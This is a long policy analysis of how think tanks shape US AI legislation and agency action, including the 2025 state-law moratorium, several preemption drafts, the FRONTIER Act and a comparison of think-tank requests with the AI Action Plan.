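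*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) describes a trial that randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this help or not. The trial covered child and family policy in the 2019–2021 Congress. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that offices that received the help were over 20% more likely to introduce bills on those subjects that included research evidence, though they did not introduce more bills. The value they said they placed on scientific evidence rose by more than 7%.

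These are some of the best results in this field, and they come from Congress. But the people who ran the trial also developed the programme. They measured the wording of bills, and a bill that refers to a randomised trial can still be a bad bill or die in committee.

A larger trial, reported by Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, tested emails to state legislators on health committees. During the first year of the Covid pandemic, the researchers sent 3,034 legislators, and their staff, up to 75 emails each from academics with short summaries of research. Another 1,016 legislators received none. The emailed legislators wrote 24% more social media posts about Covid that contained research language than the others did. The emails also changed the kind of research language they used. They wrote 67% more posts with technical terms, such as statistical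 methods, and 28% more with research-based concepts, but 31% fewer about producing or sharing new knowledge.

The academics succeeded where the college lobbyist failed to produce any tweets, but they sent far more messages, on an urgent subject, and counted any post with research language in it. The lobbyist needed legislators to endorse a particular budget item. It is evidently easier to change how legislators talk about a problem than to get them to publicly support a particular solution.

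Most AI think tanks want both to improve the evidence in bills that offices already want to write and to get their own bills introduced. When an aide comes to FAI's Samuel Hammond told only to do something on AI, he is in a similar position to the academics, because the office has asked for help and has no fixed plan. When a think tank arrives with its own bill, it is closer to the lobbyists. The 20% figure therefore supports the claim that outside experts can improve the evidence in a bill an office already wants to write, but it is a poor guide to a think tank's chances of getting its own bill introduced.

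### What the two parties cite

A think tank that relies on research for its credibility also has to consider whether both parties accept the same research. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang used a database of scientific papers to identify the research cited in 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning.

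The share of these documents that cited any science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year term.

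Only 5–6% of the cited papers appeared in documents from both sides. That figure exaggerates the division, because many papers were cited only once and so could not appear on both sides. The researchers estimated that the overlap would be 12–13% if citations were unrelated to party. Among papers cited at least twice, both parties in Congress had cited 31.1%, against an expected 58.7%. For the think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

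Some of this reflects different interests, since the parties hold hearings on different subjects. But the gap remained when the researchers compared documents with almost identical titles. In one pair, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute both wrote about the minimum wage. The first cited work on who gains and loses income, while the second cited almost only work on employment and labour supply. Only one of the 62 papers they cited between them appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute's joint project on AI and jobs with the American Enterprise Institute, which OpenAI is funding, will be interesting partly because the two will have to agree on which research to use.

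Furnas and colleagues left out centrist and bipartisan think tanks, a group that probably includes many of those working on AI. Writers also choose citations for readers to see, and the cited work may not have changed anyone's mind. Still, given the results, think tanks should be cautious about assuming that good references will make them look neutral. In a survey of about 3,500 officials, congressional aides, lobbyists and others in politics, 96% of Democrats but 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. In the same survey, 41% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans rated the AAAS, the scientific society that sends fellows to Congress, very trustworthy on public policy.

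In a later analysis by the same group, described in Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, both sides used 6.7% of papers. Nearly 70% of these were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 55% of the papers that only one side used. The shared papers were concentrated in economics, fiscal policy, regulation and health care, and absent from work on inequality, race and gender. A think tank should therefore find it easier to brief both parties on AI with well-known economics than with research on algorithmic discrimination, even if that research is sound.

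### How AI became a partisan subject

The Schiffs found no party difference in 2021, but they have since studied how one developed. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and on laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. Only 129 legislators replied, about 2% of those invited, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

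At that time, 96% of respondents supported managing AI carefully, and 65% thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed over methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry.

The state laws show a similar pattern. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. Opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct. The sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the algorithms worked. The bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail companies, whose business the algorithms threatened, had been central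 to drafting the bill.

Illinois went in the other direction. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who relied solely on AI to choose people for in-person interviews should report the race and ethnicity of applicants. Some Republicans voted against the proposal, although it carried no penalties.

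Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses can help to keep an issue bipartisan. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had testified against the bill or asked for major changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had supported it, but no academics had testified. The next year six academics backed a bill to restrict facial recognition in policing and schools, and some Republicans voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues may be right, but only two witnesses opposed the second bill, one of them from a young company with little experience of lobbying, so weak opposition could explain the Republican votes just as well.

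The researchers call one tactic in these cases "subsystem shopping". Since AI affects almost everything, supporters can present an AI bill as part of whichever policy area is least divided. For example, facial recognition in schools and policing together was an easier subject than facial recognition in policing alone. The tactic gets harder as the parties bring AI into their existing disputes and companies organise their lobbying better. Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity has been narrowing since 2022.

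They also warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure law as a first step, while Republicans accept it to avoid stronger rules. Many dual-mandate proposals, including FAI's reporting rule for frontier models, are light rules of this kind. Bipartisan support for such a rule is valuable, but it would not show that the parties agree on what should happen when a developer reports something alarming.

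It is also unclear how legislators see think tanks. The survey put them in one category with academic researchers, and both parties ranked that category second out of seven sources to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. Scott, Collier and colleagues cite earlier research in which lawmakers trusted university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks, so the high ranking may mostly reflect trust in academics. But in a draft paper on congressional hearings, Dye predicts that academics will testify most when an issue is new, and that organisations with analysis written for policymakers will take over as it matures. In AI, those organisations would include think tanks.

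### From state capitols to Congress

State legislators usually have much less help than members of Congress. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise* (Jones, 2025) reports that West Virginia's legislature employs fewer than 350 people for its 134 members, or under three each, while a member of the US House has about 15 staff, not counting committee staff. In a 2019 survey described in *How Missouri's Legislators Got Their "Science Notes"* (Issues in Science and Technology), state legislators said they relied mainly on colleagues, lobbyists and quick web searches.

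The finding that lobbyists' expertise had little effect probably generalizes better than most of the others. Camp and colleagues found it in one of the least professional state legislatures and in one of the most professional, so it does not seem to depend on staffing. The email experiment is harder to apply to Congress. Well-staffed legislatures engaged more with the emails, which suggests that Congress would too. But legislatures in states new to AI law also engaged more, and Congress in 2026 has already heard a great deal about AI. Emails like those that drew clicks in 2021 now face far more competition.

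Party competition also differs between Congress and some state legislatures. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can we make legislators more effective?*, the political scientist Mackenzie Dobson explains that members of Congress who work across party lines get more of their bills passed, because majorities are narrow and control often changes. She finds no such advantage in states where one party dominates. A think tank that can bring supporters from both parties is therefore more useful to a member of Congress than to a legislator in Hawaii or Wyoming.

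Dobson and her colleagues also studied four training programmes for newer state legislators, each lasting four or five days. Participants said the programmes had changed how they thought about their work, but they became no better at getting bills passed than colleagues who had not attended. The training covered leadership and negotiation in general, so a course on AI for congressional aides might do more. Its organisers would need to measure what the aides did afterwards rather than ask them whether it had helped, since the state legislators were confident that their training had worked.

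## How a think tank proposal became bill text: the pause on state AI laws

Most experiments on legislators last a few months, but a think tank's idea can take years to reach a bill. The proposal to pause state AI laws is unusually easy to trace because its promoters and the legislators who took it up all published their wording. Shared wording suggests that a drafter read an earlier text, but it doesn't show what the drafter would have written without it.

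### Thierer's learning period

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" for AI in an essay on 29 May 2024. Six days later he attached the essay to his testimony for Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Colorado had just passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, California was considering a bill on frontier models, and Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state proposals.

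Thierer wanted Congress to temporarily block new general-purpose AI regulators, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state and local rules that interfered with a national market. The pause would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still have applied to AI, and states could still have regulated some areas they traditionally oversee, such as education and insurance. He did not say how long the pause should last.

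He argued that legislators could use the time to find out which problems needed new rules. Congress had passed similar pauses before. A 1998 law stopped states from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law limited the regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Neither is a close match, since the first concerned taxes and the second restrained federal regulators. Critics also have a reason to doubt that a pause would be temporary, because Congress made the tax law permanent in 2016 and the spaceflight pause now runs until 2028.

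In April 2025, Thierer made the case again to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). The group had requested information, mostly about data privacy but also about state AI laws. State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

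By then he was presenting the pause as his second choice. He preferred that Congress override state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a national framework. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, as the bill that California's governor vetoed would have done. He also asked Congress to consider having the pause cover laws against AI discrimination, such as Colorado's.

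### Ten years with nothing in return

On 22 May 2025, seven weeks after Thierer sent his comments, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* quotes the text, under which no state could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

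A press report reproduced on R Street's website, *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium*, said the idea echoed R Street's 2024 proposal. The journalist Gideon Lichfield also credited Thierer with the idea, but in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), he thought the House had gone much further than Thierer, who in his view had addressed only rules for developers.

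This is partly right. The House text covered many laws on how people use AI, such as bans on deepfakes in political campaigns. But Thierer had suggested pausing laws like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. The House text was also narrower than his proposal in one respect, because it put no limit on federal rules. Thierer still defended it in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warning of more than 1,000 pending measures and noting that states could still pass technology-neutral rules.

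R Street's influence on the House is plausible but hard to separate from what Republicans already wanted. That February, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led a House task force on AI, said that AI regulation should be mostly federal, a remark Thierer quoted in his own comments. R Street's proposal for a temporary pause may have given legislators a convenient way to pursue a goal they already had.

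More than 140 organisations, from universities to labour unions, signed a letter against the moratorium because they feared that companies would face no consequences for harmful systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that general laws on civil rights and privacy would still apply, and that a state could keep a disclosure rule for AI by extending it to all similar systems. Lichfield agreed that Illinois probably didn't need a special law against racial discrimination by AI hiring tools, because such discrimination was already illegal, but argued that nobody could be sure existing law would cover every future harm.

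Lichfield supported a pause on rules for developers, but he wanted states to legislate freely on how AI is used while everyone watched the results. This is a strong reply to proposals for a learning period, because if the purpose is to learn which rules work, states will probably produce more evidence by trying different rules than by waiting.

Others wanted to narrow the moratorium. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Fung (2025) cites the history of privacy law, in which dozens of states passed their own laws while Congress stalled. Fung blames the differences between those laws for the failure of federal privacy bills in 2022 and 2024. That is a reason for Congress to act early, but it could pass a federal AI law instead of pausing state laws.

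On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add it to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Senate vote does not show equally strong opposition to preemption in general, because this ban would have lasted ten years and offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

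### Ball's exchange

That autumn Dean Ball, who had recently returned to FAI from the White House, published a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It proposed permanent disclosure duties for some developers in exchange for a three-year learning period. In *Be It Enacted*, he described those duties "as modest a cost to bear in exchange for three years of state preemption" as anyone could hope for.

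A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months would publish a safety framework explaining how it tested for dangerous abilities and at what point it would stop training a model or hold back its release. A separate model specification would set out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. A developer would have to publish one if its language model was mainly for children, or if it had at least 25 million monthly American users who might foreseeably include minors. It would also have to describe its protections for minors and keep old versions public, with reasons for each change.

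Ball used two thresholds because these risks come from different companies. Character.AI has many users for its companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily but plans to release nothing until it has built "superintelligence", so a specification for a public product would make little sense.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. In those areas, the block covered only the development, training, evaluation and release of models, so a state could still regulate how therapists use AI. People could also still sue over harm under the common law (law that judges develop case by case), which Ball considers better suited to AI than detailed regulation.

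Ball acknowledged an objection from the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who had argued that preemption works best where people broadly agree on what the rules should be. There is no such agreement on AI, and Ball took this as a reason to wait, because early state laws might regulate the wrong things. Lichfield faced the same uncertainty but preferred experiments, at least for rules on use. Their disagreement depends partly on how easily states can repeal a bad law and how much damage it does before they repeal it.

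Safety advocates could object that Ball's draft required too little of developers in return for the pause on state laws. Ball observed that most frontier developers already write the safety documents it would require. A permanent duty to publish them would still have value, since companies can withdraw voluntary promises. But the draft did not expressly require developers to follow their safety frameworks, only to have and publish them. The Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce these duties, might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

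### Pressure from the White House

In December 2025 President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. He signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts.

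An order like this can make a state law expensive to keep, but only Congress can pass a statute that overrides the state law. Even Chilson, who had defended the ten-year moratorium, said in May 2026 that the authority ultimately lay with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). At the same event, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, made the same point as Fung, that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

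In March 2026, the White House published the policy framework that McGarry praised for its balance. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft that month. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* explains that her draft would override state laws only where they conflicted with the federal act. A company that could obey both would generally have to. R Street had wanted the federal act to override much more state law.

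### Ball's draft and the June draft compared

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Like Ball's proposal, it combined federal duties for developers with a three-year limit on state AI laws.

| | Ball's draft, 2025 | June draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | New duties on developers in four subject areas | Any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model |
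| Length of the block | Three years | Three years, unless Congress renews it |
| Length of the federal safety duties | No end date | Three years, unless Congress renews them |
| Developers with safety duties | Those that spent $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months | Those that trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $50 million; the main duties start at $500 million |
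| Safety duties | Publish a safety framework | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and safety incidents, and undergo outside audits |
| Model specification | Required for widely used models and those for children | Not required |
| Enforcement | Federal Trade Commission | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |

The closest match in wording is in the June draft's section on state laws. It defines a developer as someone who "determines training or fine-tuning objectives and performs or directs training", including anyone who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of an existing model. Ball's definition contains both phrases. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the drafters probably used his text or a source that he had also used.

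The disclosure sections are much closer to SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025. That law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It treats developers with more than $500 million in revenue as large, and gives them 15 days to report a safety incident. The June draft uses all of these numbers, whereas Ball had set the casualty figure at 100 and measured developers by spending instead of revenue. Ball also built on the California law, which explains some of the similarity between his draft and the June one. The June draft omits the model specification, which owed less to California.

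Both drafts set a three-year pause, but they differ considerably in what they stop states from doing. Suppose a state required developers to test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons and to hold back any that failed. Ball's draft would apparently have left that law alone, because its four subject areas don't include safety testing. The June draft would have blocked it as a rule on development. However, the June draft would have let states regulate anything that happens when a developer deploys a model or afterwards, while Ball's draft would have blocked some duties that apply on release.

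The line between development and deployment is not always clear. A state might require a developer to publish its test results on the day it releases a model. Since the tests happen during development, a court would probably have had to decide whether the law regulated development or deployment.

Small developers would have gained the most from the June draft's limits on states. The block applied to laws about any AI model, but the federal safety duties applied only to companies with very large models and enough revenue. For other developers, neither a state nor the new federal rules could have required a particular safety test during development. General laws and lawsuits would still have applied. Ball's draft had a similar gap, but only in his four areas.

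Timing also favoured developers. States would lose their powers as soon as the law took effect, but the largest developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Because the whole law would expire after three years, the public would get only about two years of those protections. Ball's proposal required less of companies than the June draft, but it would have required the first documents within 180 days and kept the duty in force after the states regained their powers.

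Its largest addition was audits. Every six months, an independent organisation licensed by CAISI and hired by the developer would review each large developer, with access to staff and unredacted records. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The standard was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which left a lot to the auditor's judgement.

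Ball's separate plan for private governance made certification voluntary and gave developers protection from lawsuits. The June draft instead required audits of large developers and protected the auditors. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it also weakens their incentive to be careful.

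### Who wanted the bargain

Organisations that want both to promote AI and to limit its risks have good reasons to like this kind of exchange. Developers get one set of rules for building a model, and people in states without AI laws get new protections. Each half can also win votes that the other would lose. On the day the draft was released, *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026), written for the Lexington Institute think tank, called the draft arguably the most consequential step Congress had ever taken on AI.

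Many others objected for different reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants binding standards, which would go further than audits that expire after three years.

The exchange was worse for unions and consumer groups. They would accept limits on state power in return for safety duties that mainly concerned disasters with many casualties. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, but not how developers build it, even when a fault comes from how a company trained its model. The draft's benefits for workers included protection for whistleblowers and more research on job losses. Unions and consumer advocates still opposed it, and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, Tech Times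 reported. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, according to Mollenkamp, who covered the draft for Roll Call.

Some of the resistance came from the right and from industry. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trump had just signed an order that relied on voluntary reviews of frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from groups representing AI companies and from Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called preemption a "non-starter".

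Think tanks that favour preemption want different versions of it. R Street preferred comprehensive preemption, with a pause as the fallback. The Progressive Policy Institute wanted a targeted pause, and Ball wanted a pause combined with disclosure. His FAI colleague Samuel Hammond thinks the learning period is misdirected. Anyone who agrees should be reluctant to concede much for preemption, since it would leave in place most of the older rules that Hammond blames for slowing AI's spread.

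### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Four other representatives joined them, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. Obernolte's office described the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework.

The new bill would no longer block every state law on AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reporting. It would expressly preserve laws protecting minors and states' rules for their own use of AI. The summary lists the California law, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of laws the bill would override. It gives no expiry date for the federal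 duties or the preemption, so the narrower limits on states may now be permanent.

Some of the new wording brings the bill closer to Ball's proposal. The summary describes the blocked laws as "new substantive obligations on AI developers", a phrase that also appears in Ball's learning period. The bill also adopts his spending threshold of $1 billion over 36 months for large developers, but adds a requirement of more than $50 million in revenue. This partly defeats his purpose in measuring spending, because a company like Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily before it sells anything, could avoid publishing a framework until it had enough revenue. It would still have to report safety incidents if it had trained a large enough model.

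The FRONTIER Act would restrict states only in areas where it sets federal rules. Ball's reasoning for preemption was nearly the opposite. He thought it too early to legislate on three of his four areas (pricing, discrimination and mental health), and his draft imposed few federal duties there. The Act's approach partly meets Bullock's objection, since Congress would at least have settled on rules before stopping states from making their own. It also means that a group worried about discrimination would not have to give up state discrimination laws to get federal safety rules.

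The bill was lighter on developers in some ways and stricter in others. Large developers would need a compliance audit once a year instead of every six months. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate.

But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final one would last up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the danger remained. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The June draft's sections on disclosure and audits did not include this power. It would let the government hold back a model, which *The Launch Sequence* never proposed, but companies would not have to ask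 permission in advance, as they would under a licence. This power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

Thierer originally wanted to override state laws as part of a pause that would also prevent new AI regulators and licensing schemes. But two years later, legislators were offering preemption in a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license auditors.

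The narrower preemption and the protection for laws on minors suggest that the sponsors listened to critics of the June draft, which they had released to gather feedback. The published texts show what changed but not who asked for it. Comparing successive drafts with the comments that think tanks sent to the two offices would provide better evidence. Without those comments, an organisation whose recommendation appears in the July bill can't show that it influenced the text.

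The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

### Floor preemption after the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. Soon afterwards Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

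This is floor preemption. Suppose federal law gives a company 15 days to report a safety incident, one state allows 72 hours, and another allows 30 days. The federal rule would replace the 30-day limit but leave the 72-hour limit in place. A company that operates nationally would still have to meet the strictest state's deadline. Floor preemption removes most of what developers would have gained from the exchange, which may be why the new version lacks Obernolte's support.

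It can also be hard to tell which law is stricter. A state might require less frequent audits than Congress does but give auditors more access to company records. Courts comparing the laws as a whole would have to decide whether frequency or access matters more. If they compared the laws clause by clause, the state could keep its rule on access but not its audit schedule. A bill that doesn't specify which method to use would probably lead to years of litigation.

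The additions on self-improving AI resemble the quarterly reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for, but other organisations, including the Institute for Security and Technology, were working on the subject by then. The election probably explains the move to floor preemption better than any think tank's paper does, because Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House.

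She will probably still need them in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and the president could veto the bill. The FRONTIER Act also lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group of more than two dozen House members, may help them. One of its three leaders is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who was recruiting an AI fellow in October.

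Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If they do, companies will have more reason to want preemption, and more states will have laws to defend.

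## How think tanks influence agencies, and how to test their claims of credit

Agencies don't have to wait for Congress, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act do. Existing laws let agencies sign testing agreements with AI companies, exempt data centres from environmental review and redirect research money. Most advice to agencies on these decisions doesn't count as lobbying.

In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lists about 20 policy developments under the heading "Impact". Most were actions by agencies, the White House or congressional spending committees, and only a few were bills. A handful of entries describe work by FAI's staff. In most of the others, FAI notes that the government did something FAI had recommended.

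### Routes that need no new statute

Requests for information are the most open route, because anyone may answer them. Officials usually explain what they are trying to write, so a think tank can offer text that fits. In the same quarter, FAI sent comments to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, on how AI agents should identify themselves and what they should be allowed to do. It also objected to the government's proposed contract terms for buying AI, arguing that one clause was meant to solve too many problems at once. Officials can ignore such advice without explaining why.

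Think tanks also send written testimony to the congressional committees that set agency budgets. FAI's staff submitted several pieces that quarter, on subjects from student visas to Treasury fraud reporting. The committees publish a report with each spending bill, telling agencies how they want the money used. Agencies usually follow the report, even though it is not law, because the same committee will decide their next budget.

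Some instructions in these reports are firmer than others. In its report on the 2027 science budget, the House committee directed NIST to develop encryption standards that could withstand quantum computers. In another report, it only encouraged the Labor Department's training agency to favour apprenticeships in "AI infrastructure trades", such as building data centres, and asked for a progress update a year later. FAI's Daniel King had recommended training for those trades. A think tank can get a sentence like that into a committee report without persuading a majority of either chamber.

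Technical help to drafters is harder for outsiders to see. An aide or official shares a draft with an expert, who corrects definitions, points out loopholes and suggests wording. This happens with bills, and people writing executive orders or agency guidance can ask for the same help. The drafts are usually private, so often only the people involved know what changed.

An open letter's value comes from who signs it. It can show an official that a proposal has few powerful opponents, though it rarely contains usable legal text.

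Think tanks can also try to change policy through the courts. FAI has filed a brief supporting the government in a case about how far environmental review should reach. It has also started a project, Frontier Legal Defense, to defend AI against what it considers government overreach.

### What IFP asked for and what the AI Action Plan contained

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) answered the government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. The White House published the plan that July. It recommends more than 90 actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The table compares IFP's main requests with the plan's text, and its grades are judgements. The text comes from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

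| IFP's request, March 2025 | Match | What the plan contained, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt low-impact data-centre work from full environmental review, partly by reusing other agencies' exemptions | Close | New exemptions for data centres, and reuse of existing ones |
| A large programme on interpretability (working out how AI models reach their answers), possibly run through defence agencies | Close | A programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA |
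| A national security mission for the government's AI testing body | Close | CAISI to test American and foreign models for national security risks |
| Special Compute Zones, with fast permits in return for better security | Partial | Federal land and faster permits, but no zones and no duty to protect models from theft |
| A pilot military data centre that could resist top state hackers | Partial | Technical standards for high-security data centres, but no pilot |
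| Looser export limits for chips with location tracking or similar safeguards | Partial | A study of location checks on chips, but no looser limits |
| More money and powers for export enforcement | Partial | More monitoring abroad, but no new funding |
| Free hosting of American open-source models on a federal research service | Partial | Wider access to computing and models for researchers |
| Prizes for open-source models | Absent | – |
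| A programme to prove mathematically that critical software has no bugs | Absent | – |
| Research on tamper-resistant chips | Absent | – |
| Visa changes to attract AI researchers | Absent | – |
| Export limits on Nvidia's H20 chip | Absent | – |
| An "AI infrastructure czar" | Absent | – |

Three of the 14 requests have a close match and five have a partial one. A partial match can still differ greatly from the request. For example, an exemption in the export rules let a foreign company buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence. IFP calculated that a smuggler with 60 shell companies could use it to collect about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. IFP proposed a lower limit for countries suspected of smuggling, but would have kept the 1,700 limit there for chips with safeguards such as location tracking. This would have given chipmakers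 a commercial reason to add the safeguards. The plan reflected IFP's interest in location checks but left out the incentive.

The administration already wanted most of the proposals that closely matched the plan. The law had let agencies borrow each other's environmental exemptions since 2023, and the testing body already had a technical team. Two of the requests missing from the plan were harder for this administration to accept: easing immigration for foreign researchers, and stopping Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for China. IFP had argued that the H20 was 20% faster than the better-known H100 at running a trained model, although it was worse for training one. The plan called instead for controls on parts of the machines that make chips.

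Of the three close matches, the interpretability programme is the most likely sign of influence, because an administration that distrusted talk of AI safety had less obvious reason to want it. IFP had argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in combat, and the plan justified the programme in much the same way. But Dean Ball, who did most of the drafting, may have needed no prompting from IFP. CSET lists the science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as the plan's official authors, and any of them could also have asked for the programme.

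Other think tanks also saw their ideas in the plan. In *Winning the AI Race*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which works on technology and national security, wrote that it had "long advocated" a group of the plan's defence measures. These included standards for secure data centres, which overlap with IFP's request for a pilot. The two organisations' requests don't show which one, if either, the drafters used.

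### How Mythos changed the White House's position

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would have left AI companies largely free of regulation. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, and GZERO Media (2026) soon asked whether the administration would reverse itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed the company's plan to raise that number to 120 because it thought the model's hacking ability threatened national security.

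By early May, officials were considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that two months after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use the company's models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

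No think tank caused any of this, but IFP and FAI had both proposed government testing of dangerous AI abilities a year earlier, so officials in a hurry had worked-out ideas to draw on. Think tanks keep publishing plans nobody has asked for partly because a plan that looks unnecessary can become useful a couple of months later.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June.

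The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence or approval.

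Other parts of the order concern cyber defence. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. Organisations with a dual mandate could welcome almost all of these measures.

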